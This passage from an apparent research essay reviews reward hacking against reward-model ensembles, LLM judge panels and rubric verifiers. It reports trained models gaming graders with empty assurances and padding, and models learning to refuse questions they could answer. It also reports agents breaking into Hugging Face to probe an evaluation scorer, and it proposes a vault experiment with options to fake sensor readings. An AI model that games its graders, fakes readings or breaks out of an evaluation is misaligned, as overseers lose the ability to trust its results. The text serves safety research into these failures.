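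Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. A much larger "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled the comparisons and later scored the finished answers. The researchers tried three aggregation rules:

- the average of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five scores, which resembles "all positive" because one low score is enough to spoil the grade;
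- the average minus a penalty that grows with the disagreement among the five.

In one test, they generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Measured by the gold model, the ensembles improved final performance by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the comparison labels were wrong. The second and third rules showed no overoptimisation. The plain average showed some when labels were wrong, because one reward model that gives an answer far too high a score can pull the average up.

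The ensembles did less well under reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when the researchers also added a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers. Four reward models did clearly better than three, but a fifth usually added little.

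In this setup, the gold model is right by definition because it provides both the training labels and the final evaluation. The experiment can therefore show that an ensemble corrects errors its members make separately, but not what happens when the evidence they all learned from is misleading.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons to look for errors shared by every reward model in an ensemble. They trained five language models from scratch and turned each into a reward model five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. They then compared ensembles of five reward models built from the same language model with ensembles of five built from different ones. For Reddit post summaries, they picked the highest-scoring summary from a batch and checked how often a larger reward model preferred it to the original model's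 summary. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five built from the same language model, and 90% with five built from different ones.

More varied ensembles also worked better in reinforcement learning, but Eisenstein and colleagues found five flaws that even these didn't prevent. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training had pushed the outputs far from anything in the human comparisons, and all five reward models made the same errors in predicting what people would like about such outputs.

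The two teams also disagree about the lowest-score rule, which worked well for Coste and colleagues but generally gave Eisenstein and colleagues worse results than the mean or median. More cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task, which suggests that caution helps when individual graders are erratic. Caution does not protect against an answer that all the graders overrate.

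### How much independent evidence a panel of judges provides

Many researchers now use language models as judges, simply asking them whether an answer is correct. Panels of such judges make many of the same mistakes, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found. A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

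effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The result stays below 1/r, however large n becomes.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Some judges used models from the same family with different prompts. Pairs within a family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for pairs from different families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helps more than adding one with a new prompt, but at a correlation of 0.34 even an unlimited number of families would provide fewer than three independent votes. The panel still did better than any of its members.

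The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had no such advantage. Its best single judge matched or beat the majority vote on every dataset. On 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, all nine judges were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. More sophisticated ways to combine their votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. By the same formula, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so they shared fewer errors than the models did.

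Shared errors matter much more when a search targets answers that fool the whole panel. Suppose each of five judges wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten. If their errors are independent, only one bad answer in 100,000 gets past all five, and a search through 500 bad answers has about a 0.5% chance of finding one. If instead 1% of bad answers fool all five judges because of a shared flaw, the same search has a 99.3% chance of finding one. Adding five more judges with the same flaw wouldn't change that figure.

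### Training against a panel

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems without telling it the answers. An evaluator read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the model served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with repeated answers and empty assurances that the result followed logically.

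They then used four evaluators from different model families, one of which was the model in training. The reward was the average of the logarithms of their probabilities, so one very low probability could reduce it sharply. For example, if one evaluator's probability falls from 90% to 1%, the reward drops almost twice as much as it would if all four fell from 90% to 50%. This makes the rule closer to "all positive" than an ordinary average would be. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model settled on formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly. In this experiment, adding evaluators led the model to exploit errors that they shared.

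Giving a single evaluator a few correct answers worked better than adding three more evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts showed one evaluator the true answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable. With true answers to only 1%, it declined slightly. Only the evaluator saw these answers, so the model couldn't tell from a problem whether empty assurances would persuade the evaluator. The researchers didn't combine this check with the panel, so their joint effect is unknown.

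Graders can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned nothing, and "I don't know" earned half a point. The researchers made the judges strict because the models had learned to answer every question when the judges were lenient.

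Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama, one of the two models, answered twelve of these correctly, but a strict judge rejected eleven of its answers. After training, on questions it hadn't been trained on, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before. It could still produce most of them, giving the right capital for 94% of those it had refused when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

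A majority vote of five judges hardly helped. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers, and the resulting models refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Models trained with single judges of the same strictness refused between 53% and 98%. The judges came from different companies, but when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others usually did too. This shared error denied the models points they could have earned, so they weren't exploiting anything. Their accuracy and overall refusal rate looked much like those of models trained with equally strict random rejections, so these usual measures wouldn't have revealed the problem.

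### Rubrics, penalties and stronger verifiers

Another way to add channels is to divide quality into many criteria. A *rubric* lists what a good answer should do, and a language model called a verifier checks each item. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. Each answer received many readings, but one verifier produced them all, just as a single recorder might carry every signal from the vault.

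The researchers checked the results with a panel of three stronger judges that were not used in training. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With a weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but of the same kinds and in similar proportions. For example, both often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. A better grader therefore reduced the amount of exploitation but did not change the kind, though the team ran each configuration only once.

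The rubrics had a flaw that no verifier could correct. On medical questions, even with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of the prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer for 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Training made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. All the criteria in a long list can thus have the same gap, and adding more of the same kind won't fill it.

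Designers can instead add a channel for each trick they've already seen. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on medical multiple-choice questions. They rewarded correct answers and added one penalty for answering without reasoning and another for writing the reasoning in the wrong place. Qwen used these tricks in 23% of its answers after training without the penalties and 5% after training with them. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen's rate fell from 45% to 20%, but Llama's rose from 32% to 36%. Each test had only 200 questions. The researchers counted the tricks with the same kind of rules that set the penalties, so their figures can't show whether either model had found a new trick.

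Which errors a new check removes may matter more than how many. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two corrections to an automatic verifier removed equally many errors, but the resulting models differed in true accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. The paper finds that training amplifies a trick that works on many prompts and suppresses one that works on only a few. The first kind earns reward repeatedly, while improvements learned on other prompts can displace the second. An extra channel should therefore help most if it catches a trick that works across many tasks.

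Designers with a fixed budget might also buy one better judge instead of several cheap ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within a model family, models in training exploit weaker judges faster. But a better judge can also make the exploitation harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes an experiment in which models exploited judges of every size that answered without reasoning first. When the judges did reason first, training produced answers that fooled both the judges and the "gold" judge the researchers used to measure true quality. Those answers achieved a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test.

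The review also reports more encouraging results from a study that planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. An AI auditor that examined the training runs without access to the judge flagged all six runs in which hacking occurred. So evidence from outside the grading process can reveal exploitation that the grades don't show.

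### Whether trained models aim at their graders

A model can exploit its graders without having a goal about them. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout in the earlier dispute with Gwern) explains why a model trained by reward need not want reward. When an episode goes well, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the agent's actions. In the vault, it would strengthen routines like checking the lock and watching the door. Training would strengthen tampering only after the agent had tampered and earned a good grade. Until then, an agent might know that it could fake the readings but have no inclination to do so.

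Turner later specified that his argument concerns *model-free policy gradient* algorithms, which adjust a model's tendencies to act without requiring it to predict the results. His critics think capable agents will work differently. An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks those with the highest expected reward, like Cohen and colleagues' idealised agent, does aim at reward. They answer the objection that people don't generally chase their own dopamine by saying that people do pursue reward but are bad at it, and that a better reasoner would pursue it more consistently.

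The experiments that trained language models against several graders all used policy gradient algorithms, so Turner's argument applies to them. But that doesn't settle what the models learned, because policy gradient training can produce a model that reasons in words about the consequences of its actions. Such a model could plan to obtain reward even though the algorithm that trained it does no planning.

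Yue and Vance asked each judge to assess correct answers about former capitals that it hadn't seen during training. Llama refused to give between 62% and 95% of the answers that its own judge would have accepted. A model that aimed at its judge's approval, and could predict it, would have given those answers. Llama had apparently learned a cruder rule, roughly "don't answer questions about former states". Rewarded wrong answers didn't carry over to new questions either. Judges accepted their own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Both results look more like reinforced habits than a goal that points at the judge. However, small models may simply be unable to predict a judge after 120 training steps, so the results are weaker evidence about stronger models.

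Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar hint. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without it. With the weak verifier, this probability peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the verifier's scores kept rising. The later gains in score therefore fit better with a collection of tricks that happened to work on that verifier, since the model was no longer becoming more likely to write as it would with the rubric in view.

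Habits can still spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned them. *Wrong the Same Way* cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that reward hacking learned in production training generalised into broader misalignment. A model that starts with a few tricks for getting reward may end up with a more general disposition, though not necessarily a desire for good grades.

More capable systems appear to have tried to find out how they are scored. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported cheating by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. That August, it published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

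An agent might study its grader because it wants a high score, because it is unsure what its task requires, or out of habit, if its training had rewarded investigating its surroundings. The incident is stronger evidence than the experiments with small models that an agent can treat its grader as worth investigating. It doesn't show what the agents would have done if they had fully understood the grader, or whether more graders would have made any difference.

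### Why exploitation rates do not reveal the goal

The maths model's empty assurances have at least three possible explanations. Training may have strengthened a way of writing that earned reward, with no goal behind it. The model may have learned to aim for solutions that *sound* conclusive, a mistaken goal that doesn't refer to any evaluator. Or it may have learned to seek the evaluators' approval, a goal that points at the composite record. All three would produce the same solutions, because in that experiment the assurances sounded conclusive, had earned reward before and won approval.

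Good conduct under more graders is just as ambiguous. A model that stops cheating may not have the intended goal, like the vault agent that guards the diamond only because faking is harder. It may only have lost a habit that is no longer rewarded. Adding a real grader usually makes the grades more accurate, which helps the intended goal according to the earlier label-error calculation. It also makes cheating harder and may lengthen the description of the record. None of these studies separated the effect of a longer description from the other two effects, so they can't show whether extra channels make a record-pointing goal harder to learn.

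### An experiment that would separate the goals

To isolate the effect on learning, researchers would need to vary the number of channels while keeping the accuracy of the grades and the difficulty of tampering fixed. They would also need a task in which they always know the truth. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a simple example. A language model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table in the prompt, and the verifier checks only the last pair. An answer with only the last pair right earns the same reward as a fully correct one, but the researchers can tell them apart.

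A small simulated vault would offer the same certainty and allow separate channels. Researchers could train many copies of one model to guard the diamond, with the grade depending on three channels for some copies, ten for others and thirty for the rest. The grade would be positive only if all the channels were positive. Every grade in training would match the truth, so grading errors couldn't favour the record.

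Each channel would also have to affect some grades, or a short list of channels would fit them all. The researchers could ensure this by staging thefts in which every channel except one wrongly reports success. The remaining channel makes the grade bad, which is correct, so the intended goal still fits. Any list that omits that channel wrongly predicts a good grade. If each channel is the only one to detect the theft in some cases, the full list is the only list that fits, although shorter descriptions such as "every reading the grader uses" and "the final score" also fit. With 600 staged thefts in every group, each channel would detect 200 in the group with three channels, 60 in the group with ten and 20 in the group with thirty.

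After training ends, the researchers would offer the model actions that it has never had before. On these test nights, guarding the diamond succeeds 60% of the time, and the new actions always work. A model should choose as follows, depending on what it has learned:

| New action, offered as an alternative to guarding | Intended goal | Goal: all graded readings good | Goal: final score good | Habits only |
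|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the diamond go and fake every graded reading | declines | accepts | accepts | declines |
| Make the diamond safe, but cause every channel to report a theft | accepts | declines | declines | declines |
| Let the diamond go and overwrite only the final score | declines | declines | accepts | declines |
| Let the diamond go and fake instruments that the grader ignores | declines | declines | declines | declines |

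The first action takes a single step whether there are three channels or thirty, so adding channels doesn't make them harder to fake. The second distinguishes a model that cares about the diamond from one that just continues its routine, since both would turn down the first. The fourth would identify models that try any new action or confuse the graded channels with others. Before each choice, the researchers should ask the model to predict where the diamond will be and what each channel will show. If it can't, they can learn little about its goal from its choice.

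If added channels make the record-pointing goal harder to learn, fewer models in the thirty-channel group should accept the first action. The effect should depend on what the models know about grading. To test this, half of the copies could read a description of the grader before training, which would give them a short way to refer to all its inputs. The number of channels should make little difference to those copies, while acceptance among the rest should fall as channels are added, unless they work out for themselves that something combines the readings.

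Each training run counts as one observation, because a trained model that makes the same choice a thousand times is evidence of only one learned goal. Suppose 30% of the models with three channels accept the first action, compared with 10% of those with thirty. Researchers would need about 62 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three group sizes and two levels of knowledge make six groups, or 372 runs. Yue and Vance carried out 814 runs, so 372 is practical for small models.

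Some results would be hard to interpret. A language model may refuse to fake readings because its earlier training discouraged deception, so the researchers would have to describe the actions neutrally or start with a model that has had no such training. The staged thefts might also teach a model to distrust false readings in general, and they contain 29 false readings when there are thirty channels but only two when there are three. To test for this, the researchers could add a group with thirty instruments in the vault, only three of which count towards the grade. The other 27 would also give false readings during the staged thefts. If this group behaved like the ordinary thirty-channel group, the false readings would be a likelier explanation than the length of the record.

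Most small models might turn down all four actions, as one would expect from Turner's argument. The researchers would then learn nothing about the effect of the number of channels and would have to repeat the experiment with models that can plan. Those models are also more likely to understand graders without a description, so the half that reads a description might behave no differently from the half that doesn't.
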